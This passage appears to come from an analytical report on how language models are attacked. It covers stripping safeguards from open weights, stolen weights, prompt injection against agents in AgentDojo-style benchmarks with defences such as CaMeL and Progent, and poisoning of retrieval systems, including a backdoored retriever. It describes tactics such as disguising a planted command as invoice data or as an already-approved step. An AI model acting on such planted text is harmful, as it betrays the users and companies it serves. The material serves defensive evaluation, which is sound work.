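Training for ten thousand steps costs little. Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes roughly nine hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, by the usual rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per token. OpenAI's imagined attacker could afford many thousands of times as much, so the experiment doesn't show that filtering would stop them. Gathering 300 million tokens of relevant text may be the greater obstacle, at least for a novice, and someone who can do that may need the model less.

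Filtering also fails if the attacker supplies the missing knowledge, because the filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt, such as text fetched by a search tool. Adding circuit breaking (another name for representation rerouting) helped against this, but no combination of defences in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents to read. The result for a filtered model therefore depends on whether testers let the attacker use a search engine, as almost any real attacker could.

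OpenAI got a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It had roughly halved the amount of some biology data in training, and it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. After OpenAI removed both models' refusals, the two models did about equally well in biology. The two studies are compatible, because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all the relevant documents, not half. Important facts usually appear in many documents, so a model can probably still learn them from the half that remains. The models O'Brien and colleagues trained were also small and weak by current standards, and nobody knows whether a much larger model could work out the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

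Other researchers have kept trying to protect models whose training data included the hazardous material. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tests safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. Simpler methods that involve no fine-tuning still extracted harmful knowledge from the protected models, including abliteration, which suppresses the activation pattern behind refusals. The paper also proposes a training method that anticipates abliteration and reports that it makes both abliteration and fine-tuning less successful. A developer who had tested the older safeguards only against fine-tuning would have missed the easier attacks, even though they require the same access to the weights as fine-tuning.

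### Moonshot and the hacking data

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied data removal to a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. During development, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software, which nobody had set out to teach it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot attributed the skill to security material in the later training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both before publishing the weights and kept the general coding tasks.

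Moonshot then tested versions with and without the removal. In each task, an agent receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to use the flaw to run code of its choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's figures.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
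|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 (its predecessor) | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model still did far better than its predecessor. An attacker could recover the lost performance by trying each task several times. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would overtake the unfiltered model's score on its fifth try. It would probably take more tries than that because tasks vary in difficulty, but someone who runs the model on their own computers can make as many as they can pay for.

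The test also used the released model without further fine-tuning. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune it on security material, which is easy to find because defenders publish so much of it. *Deep Ignorance* offers little reassurance because O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training, whereas Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the existing K3 model and removed material only from later stages. Hacking also relies more on general programming skill than on rare facts, and Moonshot deliberately kept that skill. The figure of 81 per cent is therefore a minimum for an attacker with the weights.

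Refusals add little protection when an attacker holds the weights. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3 per cent of harmful requests when asked directly and up to 99.4 per cent when the attacker had more control over how it generated its answer.

According to Maier, Moonshot defends the release by saying that it doesn't want open weights to extend the limit of what AI can do in hacking, and that closed models released at least three months earlier still outperform K3.1 Pro. The company also expects open weights to help defenders, such as teams checking old software that few people review for security. In Moonshot's own test, the removal moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it, which would make the marginal risk small.

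Independent tests suggest a larger addition to what attackers can do. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model matched a closed Anthropic model from June 2026 on three new simulated networks, and AISI calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot's test uses single flaws in known programs, while attacking a simulated network takes a long series of steps, so a model can trail DeepSeek's on Moonshot's test and still give attackers a new capability against networks. The predecessor, K3, had already set a record among open models in a test by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, scoring 32 per cent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June.

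AISI's results are consistent with Moonshot's claim to be behind the best closed models, but they also illustrate how little being behind limits total risk. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models matched the abilities of closed ones after 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI says the gap has broadly held since then, while the abilities of open and closed models have risen together. A rule requiring open models to stay a few months behind would allow that rise to continue. The companies that run closed models can monitor and block misuse during those months, but nobody can do this for an equally capable open model once it is released.

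### Stolen weights

These experiments apply to a closed model only if an attacker first obtains its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, is the most detailed public study of how that could happen. It describes 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, including bribing staff and breaking into the computers that run the model. It also defines five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

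The RAND report is better evidence of what attackers could do than of how often they will succeed. Known leaks don't establish that rate either. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. That shows how quickly weights can spread once many people have them, but a company that keeps its weights in-house faces a different risk. Successful thefts by intelligence services may also never become public.

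The possible effect of theft is easier to calculate than its probability. Take the invented success rates used earlier, 5 per cent for attackers who can only send queries and 95 per cent for those with the weights. Suppose that every attacker starts with queries only, and that a thief who gets the weights publishes them for everyone. If the chance of theft is *q*, the expected success rate is 5 + 90*q* per cent. A 1 per cent chance of theft raises the expected rate to 5.9 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance raises it to 14 per cent. The rate doubles when the chance of theft is about 1 in 18.

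A thief might well keep the weights private, since publishing them would give rivals the same advantage. The average success rate across attackers would then hardly change, because only one attacker would have gained anything. But that attacker is likely to be a state or a well-organised criminal group, which could do far more damage with each success than an ordinary user. An experiment like OpenAI's, with a large budget and no safeguards, is therefore the relevant one for a developer worried about such a thief, even if the developer never intends to release the weights.

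## Experiments on attackers who control what an agent reads

The email sender can't alter the company's assistant or see its replies, and can only write something that the assistant may read. The attack's success also depends on whether the attacker can study the model beforehand and whether they know what the employee will ask. Researchers have measured the effects of both, mostly with AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues also used.

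### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four applications: an office workspace (with email, calendar and files), the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each test pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill stored in a file, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account.

Before the test starts, the software puts the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as inside the bill. The agent then receives the user's request and a list of tools, which are functions for reading files, making payments and so on. It calls tools and reads the results as text until it has an answer. One of those results contains the planted text, which the agent may ignore or act on. Afterwards, one program inspects the agent's answer and the application's data to check whether the agent did the user's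 task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, which combine within each application into 629 tests. Its designers identified the tool calls each user task requires and planted the attacker's text where those calls would return it. The benchmark's attack success rates therefore depend on the assumption that the agent reads the text. If only one in ten employee requests at a company led the assistant to the attacker's email, an attack that works 50 per cent of the time on the benchmark would work 5 per cent of the time there.

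Debenedetti and colleagues also found that an attacker who doesn't know the names of the user and the model loses little by leaving them out. Their standard attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 45.8 per cent of tests when it named neither, and in 47.7 per cent when it named both correctly. With a wrong name for the user, success fell to 23.2 per cent.

### Access to the model and knowledge of the task

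Hofer and colleagues varied the attacker's access and knowledge separately, using 80 of AgentDojo's pairs. Their white-box attacker ran GCG, the gradient-guided search, and their black-box attacker ran TAP, in which a language model writes and revises the attacks. Each method had a version in which the attacker knew the user's exact task and a "universal" version in which it did not. The universal attacker used 18 pairs from three of the applications to develop one piece of wording to put around any goal.

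| Attack | Access | Knowledge of the user's task | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights | Exact task | 23.0% | Below 1% |
| GCG | Weights | Range of tasks | 24.1% | Below 1% |
| TAP | Queries | Exact task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP | Queries | Range of tasks | 45.2% | 4.7% |

Qwen3-4B is a small open-weight model. GPT-5's weights are not public, so the GCG results for it come from texts developed on open models.

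The universal TAP attack also succeeded at least once on 30 per cent of the pairs within four attempts at GPT-5, which is more than four single tries at 4.7 per cent could produce. The figure is higher because each "attempt" is a complete run of the search, which produces one text, and Hofer and colleagues tested each text six times, so each pair had 24 chances of success.

The successes were also spread unevenly across the pairs. About 90 of the 1,920 trials (4.7 per cent) succeeded, all of them on 24 of the 80 pairs. Each pair had 24 trials, so the attack worked about 16 per cent of the time on those 24 pairs. If an email sender sent four different texts and the agent read each of them once, the attack would work on roughly 15 per cent of all pairs, half the published 30 per cent. The version of TAP that knew the exact task succeeded on only about 14 per cent of pairs, but its success rate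 on those pairs was about twice as high.

### Why more access gave a weaker attack

Someone with Qwen's weights can run both TAP and GCG, so the best white-box attack on that model succeeds at least 45.2 per cent of the time. GCG's success rate of 24.1 per cent measures how well GCG searched.

GCG gained nothing from the gradients in this setting. When Hofer and colleagues replaced them with random choices, success on the Slack and workspace tasks rose from about 25 to about 33 per cent. GCG could also change only 30 tokens around a fixed, plain statement of the attacker's goal, and it mostly produced gibberish, while TAP could rewrite the whole message in ordinary language. Going by the paper's settings, GCG tried about 205,000 variations in each run and TAP no more than about 120.

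TAP also had the advantage of using GPT-5 to write its attacks. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them instead, universal TAP succeeded on Qwen only 10.7 per cent of the time, well below universal GCG. So for attackers who don't know the user's task, whether the black-box method outperforms GCG depends on which model they can use to write the attacks.

### Not knowing what the user will ask

Knowing the user's exact task barely changed the attacker's success rate against Qwen when GPT-5 wrote the attacks, but raised it from 10.7 to 36.6 per cent when GPT-5-mini wrote them. Knowing the task therefore helps an attacker a lot when the model writing the attacks is weak but very little when it is strong, at least against a target as easy to attack as Qwen.

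A single text can work across many requests partly because the agent's input already includes the user's data and instructions for using the tools, so the attacker doesn't have to supply them.

The attacker may still need to know what kind of application the agent works in. Hofer and colleagues left the travel agency out of the universal attacker's practice set. On Qwen, the universal TAP text worked nearly as well in the travel agency as elsewhere. On GPT-5, it still worked on new combinations of tasks in the three familiar applications but never in the travel agency. This is weak evidence, because there were only 20 travel pairs and the success rate elsewhere was near 5 per cent, but it suggests that an attacker who knows the assistant handles invoices has an advantage over one who knows nothing about it.

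### Practising on a different model

An email sender who can't query the company's assistant might practise on another model instead. Hofer and colleagues tested this by trying GCG texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models.

| Target | Success, attacks for an exact task | Success, universal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
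| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The texts kept about half their effect on much larger models from the same family and lost nearly all of it on most other models. Hofer and colleagues also cite a public competition in which 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model. A company that builds its assistant on an open-weight model therefore gives outsiders a good surrogate, even if it uses a larger version than they can run.

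This experiment is too narrow to show that attacks on small models don't transfer. It covers only strings of odd tokens tuned on one model, and GCG can also tune a string on several models at once, which might help it transfer. The prose that TAP writes might also transfer differently, though Hofer and colleagues found that its style had to change with the target. Texts posing as an official override often worked on Qwen on the first try but mostly failed on GPT-5, where texts that made the attacker's action look like part of the user's job worked instead.

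### Tailored attacks and repeated attempts

Attacks written for a particular model can work far better than a benchmark's standard ones. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time in the workspace application. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK's AISI then developed new attacks using some of the workspace tasks and tested them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. It also worked in the other three applications, so the red-teamers, like Hofer's universal attacker, did not need to know the user's exact request.

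CAISI also repeated its attacks, and average success across five attacker goals rose from 57 per cent after one attempt to 80 per cent after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so these attacks must have had almost no chance of working in some cases. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and their success rates differed widely. CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately, because an average gives equal weight to the harmless email and the ransom.

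Anthropic publishes similar figures for its Claude models, most of them from tests by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 had no equivalent figures. The figures in the table come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, *Prompt Injection Robustness* (a web summary of Anthropic's results), and the Japanese site TechFeed.

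| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63.0% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Without added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Older Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | Near zero after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

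The rows come from different tests, so they don't form a trend, but Opus 5 clearly did better than Opus 4.8 on the same test. According to TechFeed, Claude models had almost stopped failing the older benchmark, so the newer one replaced it. When Anthropic released the later Mythos 5.1, it called the model its most robust so far on the newer benchmark.

These low rates were mostly measured against an attacker with a library of existing attacks. The newer benchmark uses 1,130 of them across 28 scenarios. VentureBeat reports that when Gray Swan instead ran an adaptive attacker against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, 7.03 per cent of single attempts succeeded, or 2.09 per cent with Anthropic's added safeguards. The benchmark rate was 0.5 per cent, so the adaptive attacker succeeded about 14 times as often without the safeguards and four times as often with them. The scenarios also differ, so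 adaptation may not account for all of the gap. For browser agents, The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios with Anthropic's own software around the model. If all 129 were independent, a true failure rate of up to about 2 per cent could still produce that result.

### An attacker who sees only successes

Both TAP and the CAISI red-teamers had more feedback than an email sender would get. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an automated attacker whose feedback is closer to an email sender's. The attacker does not know the user's request or which defence the agent has, and it never sees the agent's replies. It learns only how many times the attack succeeded among the user requests that led the agent to its text, much as a fraudster can count the payments that arrive. A language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) studies the results of earlier texts,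 guesses why they worked or failed, and writes a new one. It does this six times for each goal.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against both this attacker and AgentDojo's standard fixed attack. The table gives most of their results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and easily fooled model.

| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | AutoDojo | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
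| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PromptGuard | Removes suspicious text | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| DataFilter | Removes suspicious text | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| PIGuard | Removes suspicious text | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Removes suspicious text | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Progent | Restricts actions | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | Restricts actions | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
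| CaMeL | Restricts actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

AutoDojo sometimes does worse than the fixed attack because Ma and colleagues required it to produce a new text each time. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher figure in each row is the fairer estimate.

The detector PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28 per cent of AutoDojo's. PIGuard looks for sentences that read like commands, and AutoDojo learned to write the attacker's goal as ordinary data, such as payment details on an invoice. Nasr and colleagues achieved a 71 per cent success rate against PIGuard, but they used a different model, made many more queries and had access to the detector's scores, so the gap between the two results can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

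This attacker's success rate fell from 28.0 to 23.4 per cent when Ma and colleagues gave it more information about the defence, showing it PIGuard's internal scores and why each text had failed. It tailored its texts so closely to getting past the filter that they became less persuasive to the agent. The attacker could have ignored the extra information, so the fall reflects a poor search for effective texts. It may also be partly chance, since the difference is about 18 of 389 cases in a single run. Separate feedback on each user task did help in the travel agency, where it raised the success rate from 8.6 to 15.7 per cent.

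AutoDojo also succeeded more often when the user left more for the agent to decide. Against PIGuard, it succeeded in 17.3 per cent of cases where the user specified the whole task, 31.1 per cent where the agent had to look up a detail such as the amount to pay, and 54.2 per cent where the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. The last group contains only 24 cases built on four user tasks, and the pattern did not appear in one of the three applications of a second benchmark. Still, it makes sense that an attacker needs to know less about a request that leaves more to the documents.

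The choice of model mattered more than most of the defences. With no defence, 0.3 per cent of the fixed attacks and 1.8 per cent of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5. A developer who tested a new filter on that model with fixed attacks would measure an attack success rate near zero whether or not the filter worked.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Some defences assume that the model may be fooled and limit which actions it can then take, instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version in which the agent chooses its tools before it reads anything from outsiders. An agent that has to summarise an inbox picks only the tool for reading email, so a planted text can't make it send email. This cut the success rate of their strongest attack on GPT-4o to 7.5 per cent. The defence can't help when the agent can't know in advance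 which tools it will need, or when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, which is true of 17 per cent of AgentDojo's tests.

CaMeL uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program for carrying it out. The other reads untrusted emails and documents but can't call any tools. Before each action, ordinary software checks where every value came from, so it can block a payment if the account number came from a stranger's email. ROPE makes a similar check on sensitive values, and FIDES labels data by how trustworthy and confidential it is. Progent limits the agent to a list of permitted tool calls. A language model writes this list for each request and can extend it as the agent works.

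In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues warned in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that researchers had validated CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and similar defences only on static attacks, though they acknowledged that Progent's designers had also tried adaptive attacks on the model that writes its rules and reported success rates of 0.5 to 4.2 per cent. Tests on static attacks had made earlier defences look strong until Nasr and colleagues broke them, and nobody had independently tested the whole newer group against adaptive attacks.

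Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Their attack presented the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already approved, so that the rule-writing model might permit it.

| Application | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
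| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, probably more because the attack was weak than because Progent was strong. The attack was a single handwritten template, not optimised by search, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect its polite disguise made the agent less likely to obey. The workspace results can't be used to judge Progent, since the agent ignored the planted text there even without a defence. Progent reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

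AutoDojo provides a broader test. CaMeL, ROPE, Progent and DRIFT all kept the attacker's success rate below 10 per cent on GPT-4o-mini and on the other four models. This is the best evidence so far that restricting actions works better than filtering text. However, the test falls short of a worst case because the attacker was limited to six tries per goal and did not know which defence it faced. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, it would know the full design. Ma and colleagues also developed the attacks on Progent and DRIFT against a cheaper supporting model than the one in the final test, so those two figures are lower bounds on the attacker's success rate. Some of the same researchers designed ROPE and DRIFT.

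The restrictions also stop agents from doing some useful work. The GPT-4o-mini agent completed 26.3 per cent of its ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 66.7 per cent without it. The loss depends heavily on the model. In a test of OpenAI's o3 cited by Narisetty and colleagues, the agent completed 77 per cent of tasks with CaMeL and 84 per cent without it. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Progent cut GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 46.7 per cent to 6.7 per cent. A company with that result would probably loosen the rules, leaving its assistant with a weaker defence than the one the researchers tested.

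Restricting an agent's actions does not stop attacks that use only permitted actions. For example, when a user asks for a hotel recommendation, one hotel's listing can persuade the agent to choose it, and when a user asks for a summary, a planted document can make it misleading. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes such attacks from its goals.

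## Experiments on attackers who can only add documents

Suppose a supplier adds a file to the company's shared folder saying that customers have 90 days to ask for a refund, when they have 30. The file contains no instructions, so filters that look for commands and limits on the agent's actions won't stop it. But the file still has to reach the model, and the model has to answer from it rather than from the company's genuine documents.

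### How a retrieval system chooses its evidence

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that software looks up when the question arrives. Beforehand, software splits each document into chunks, often a few hundred characters long. A program called the retriever turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the retriever turns it into numbers too and picks the chunks whose numbers are closest. In many commercial systems, a reranker then reads the question together with each of those chunks, which is slower but more accurate than comparing numbers, and keeps the best few. The language model uses the remaining chunks to write the answer.

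Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derive two conditions for a planted text. It must be among the texts the model receives, and it must lead the model to give the attacker's answer. The chance of success is therefore roughly

P(the text reaches the model) × P(the model gives the attacker's answer, if the text reaches it).

These conditions can conflict because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no false answer.

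### PoisonedRAG

The attacker in *PoisonedRAG* can't read the document collection or query the language model. They have the retriever's weights in the white-box version and no access to the retriever in the black-box version. In both, they know the exact question and plant five texts for it. The tested system has no reranker and passes five texts to the model, so the planted texts are enough to fill every place.

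Zou and colleagues used a language model to write short passages supporting a wrong answer, and put the question at the start of each passage. They tested 100 factual questions from each of three standard sets. The table gives results for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with Google's PaLM 2 answering from a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages.

| Planted text | Planted share of the texts the model received | Success |
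|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Question and false passage (black-box) | 96% | 97% |
| False passage and text optimised with the retriever's weights (white-box) | 100% | 97% |

On the other two question sets, the black-box attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time for HotpotQA and 91 per cent for MS-MARCO, compared with 94 and 90 per cent for the white-box attack. Having the retriever's weights didn't help, probably because the black-box texts already filled nearly every place in the retriever's results.

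The 97 per cent success rate was therefore measured on a model that saw almost nothing except the attacker's texts. When the system retrieved more than five texts, it also retrieved genuine ones, and the success rate fell. The result also depends on the model. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the black-box attack on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, because PaLM 2 is no longer available, and got 62 per cent. They attribute the difference mainly to the change of model. Across ten newer models, the success rate ranged from 54 to 76 per cent.

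### Fewer planted texts and more genuine ones

The paper on a later attack, CorruptRAG, calls it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can outnumber the correct texts. Its attacker plants one document per question. The document describes the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as current, so genuine documents that give the correct answer seem out of date.

Lu and colleagues compared their own one-document attack, ToxicRAG, with CorruptRAG and other attacks under the same limit. ToxicRAG succeeded 86 to 91 per cent of the time on Natural Questions, depending on the model, and 61 to 63 per cent on MS-MARCO. The best other attack was never more than 11 percentage points behind. But in the main Natural Questions tests, the searched collection contained only 115 to 127 genuine passages and the 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was false. Lu and colleagues warn against treating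 these figures as results for the full collection, and test larger collections separately.

A large collection doesn't protect a system by itself. Zou and colleagues repeated their attack on a collection of 21 million Wikipedia chunks, and it still succeeded 95 per cent of the time on the Natural Questions set. Only five texts reach the model, so millions of irrelevant ones make little difference. The number of genuine texts that answer the same question matters much more. In the original Natural Questions collection, only one of the top five texts is correct for most questions. Zhang and colleagues added more correct texts in two steps and ran the attacks again.

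| Collection | PoisonedRAG: planted share | PoisonedRAG: success | CorruptRAG: planted share | CorruptRAG: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 62% | 95% | 88% |
| More correct texts | 48% | 11% | 40% | 50% |
| Many more correct texts | 19% | 3% | 17% | 20% |

The planted share is again the share of the five texts the model received. These shares are too high for one planted text per question, so Zhang and colleagues must have planted about five per question for CorruptRAG, and the table doesn't show how well a single document would work. CorruptRAG did work better than PoisonedRAG when planted texts were in the minority. When about two of the five texts were planted, CorruptRAG succeeded half the time and PoisonedRAG about one time in nine. This holds only for the version of CorruptRAG in which a language model rewrites the planted text. The success rate of the version with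 a fixed template fell from 89 to 14 per cent and then to zero.

The added texts closely matched the questions, which favours the defender. Still, the result suggests that a supplier would find it harder to falsify a refund period stated in twenty company documents than a technical specification stated in one.

Attackers who can also query the system may do better when genuine documents outnumber theirs. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who adds a few documents and can send queries to the public interface and read the answers. The attack spreads a false claim over several documents that each look harmless, and the model reaches the false conclusion by combining them. It remained effective when genuine passages outnumbered planted ones by four to one. Against a defence that looks for unusual patterns in the model's attention, it succeeded 72.3 per cent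 of the time on Natural Questions, while earlier attacks managed at most 16.7 per cent. The supplier in our example could practise the attack on a help page open to customers, but not on an assistant that only employees can use.

### Chunking and reranking

Most of these experiments leave out two of the four stages. They add the planted texts to the collection whole, without chunking, and use no reranker. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (June 2026), Nie, Li and colleagues tested three existing attacks on a simple system with only a retriever and a language model, then on a fuller one with chunking and reranking. They also designed a new attack for the fuller system, CRCP (chunk-aware and rerank-consistent poisoning). The table gives success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o writing the answers.

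| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.20% | 13.25% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.17% | 15.13% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.33% | 32.16% |
| CRCP | 92.81% | 92.19% |

Nie and colleagues offer two reasons why the older attacks collapsed. First, splitting a document can separate the part that resembles the question from the part that contains the false answer. With chunks of 128 characters, the best piece of a typical PoisonedRAG document kept only 32 per cent of the whole document's similarity to the question. Second, rerankers give higher scores to passages that answer the question on their own, which a text tuned only for the retriever may not do. CRCP is tuned against both a retriever and a reranker, and over several chunk sizes, so that each piece still works by itself. The best piece of a CRCP document kept 81 per cent of the similarity.

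The simple set-up therefore made the older attacks look far more dangerous than they would be against a product with all four stages. But a company that tested its full product with only those three attacks would underestimate the risk. It would report a success rate of at most 32 per cent, when an attack designed for the product could reach 92 per cent. In the terms used earlier, the search gap is at least 60 percentage points. Testing a more realistic system gives a misleadingly low figure unless the attacker can also adapt to it.

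An attacker needs some access to adapt to the fuller system. The main version of CRCP assumes that the attacker has open-source surrogate models from the same family as the victim's. A fallback version needs the reranker's scores instead. The surrogate assumption is plausible if the target company uses a popular public reranker, but a supplier would rarely see the scores. When Nie and colleagues left the reranker out of the tuning, success fell to 55.8 per cent, which may be closer to what an attacker without a suitable surrogate could achieve. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact chunk size, although small chunks weakened CRCP. With 128-character chunks, its success rate on the same questions and model ranged from 70 to 85 per cent, depending on the retriever, the reranker and how the software processed the chunks.

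These figures come from a single preprint, and there are reasons to doubt the exact size of the fall. The false passages in the original PoisonedRAG are only about 30 words long, so even with the question in front, they would normally fit inside one of the study's 512-character chunks, and splitting should not have damaged them. They also answer the question directly, so a reranker is supposed to rank them highly. Zou and colleagues had tried PoisonedRAG on a system that checks whether retrieved texts are relevant, and it still succeeded 78 per cent of the time. The preprint is also inconsistent about which part of CRCP matters most. According to the text, success falls furthest without the reranker, but the accompanying table shows a larger fall, to 43.4 per cent, when CRCP stops requiring each piece to be coherent. The general lesson about adapting attacks fits Nasr and colleagues' results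 on other defences, but the 13.25 per cent figure needs support from other experiments before anyone relies on it.

### Models that check what they read

The developer's system prompt can also weaken poisoning. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *DisarmRAG*, ran five existing attacks on three models with different system prompts. One prompt asked only for short answers, and another told the model to check the retrieved texts for false information and use its knowledge of the world. With the checking prompt, PoisonedRAG's black-box success rate fell from 91 to 44 per cent on GPT-4o mini and from 81 to 24 per cent on DeepSeek R1. Dai and colleagues report an average fall from 82.3 to 22.3 per cent, but the results they print for the five attacks show an average fall from about 77 to 27 per cent. That is still a large drop for a change of one or two sentences in the prompt.

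This protection is probably much weaker for a company's own documents. The test questions are about public facts, many of which a model learned during training. A model that wasn't trained on the company's refund policy can't tell from its training whether 30 or 90 days is correct, though it might detect that two documents conflict.

Dai and colleagues let the attacker add documents and also publish an altered retriever on a site such as Hugging Face, where developers download free models. In this attack, called DisarmRAG, the retriever answers questions the attacker has chosen by bringing up a planted instruction telling the model not to check its evidence. On other questions it behaves almost normally, and its score on a standard retrieval benchmark changes by less than 1 per cent. DisarmRAG succeeded 94 per cent of the time on Natural Questions with GPT-4o mini, compared with 48 per cent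 for PoisonedRAG, the best of the older attacks.

The 94 per cent success rate applies only if the company installs that retriever. The attacker's false passages are built like PoisonedRAG's, so without the altered retriever they should succeed about 48 per cent of the time. If the probability of installation is *a*, the expected success rate is about 48 + 46*a* per cent. A 1 per cent chance of installation adds less than half a percentage point, and a 50 per cent chance adds 23 percentage points.

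Dai and colleagues show that developers use retrievers from strangers. One popular model has more than 355 modified versions on Hugging Face, and a Korean version had over 85,000 downloads. An attacker could therefore find users, but these figures don't measure how likely any particular company is to pick the attacker's version. The attacker must also get documents into that company's collection, and must choose the target questions before publishing the retriever or an update that the company installs.

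### Not knowing the exact question

Ten of the 13 attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested in their benchmark assume that the attacker knows the exact question. For the other three, AgentPoison, BadRAG and Phantom, the attacker needs to know only a word or phrase that the question will contain. But all three require the retriever's weights, and AgentPoison also requires knowledge of the document collection. Their goal is also easier, because they are only meant to make the system refuse to answer. On Natural Questions, AgentPoison succeeded 99 per cent of the time, BadRAG 35 per cent and Phantom 0 per cent. None exceeded 5 per cent once the collection contained more correct texts. BadRAG and Phantom did much worse than their designers had reported, so their low rates may partly reflect differences in the set-up.

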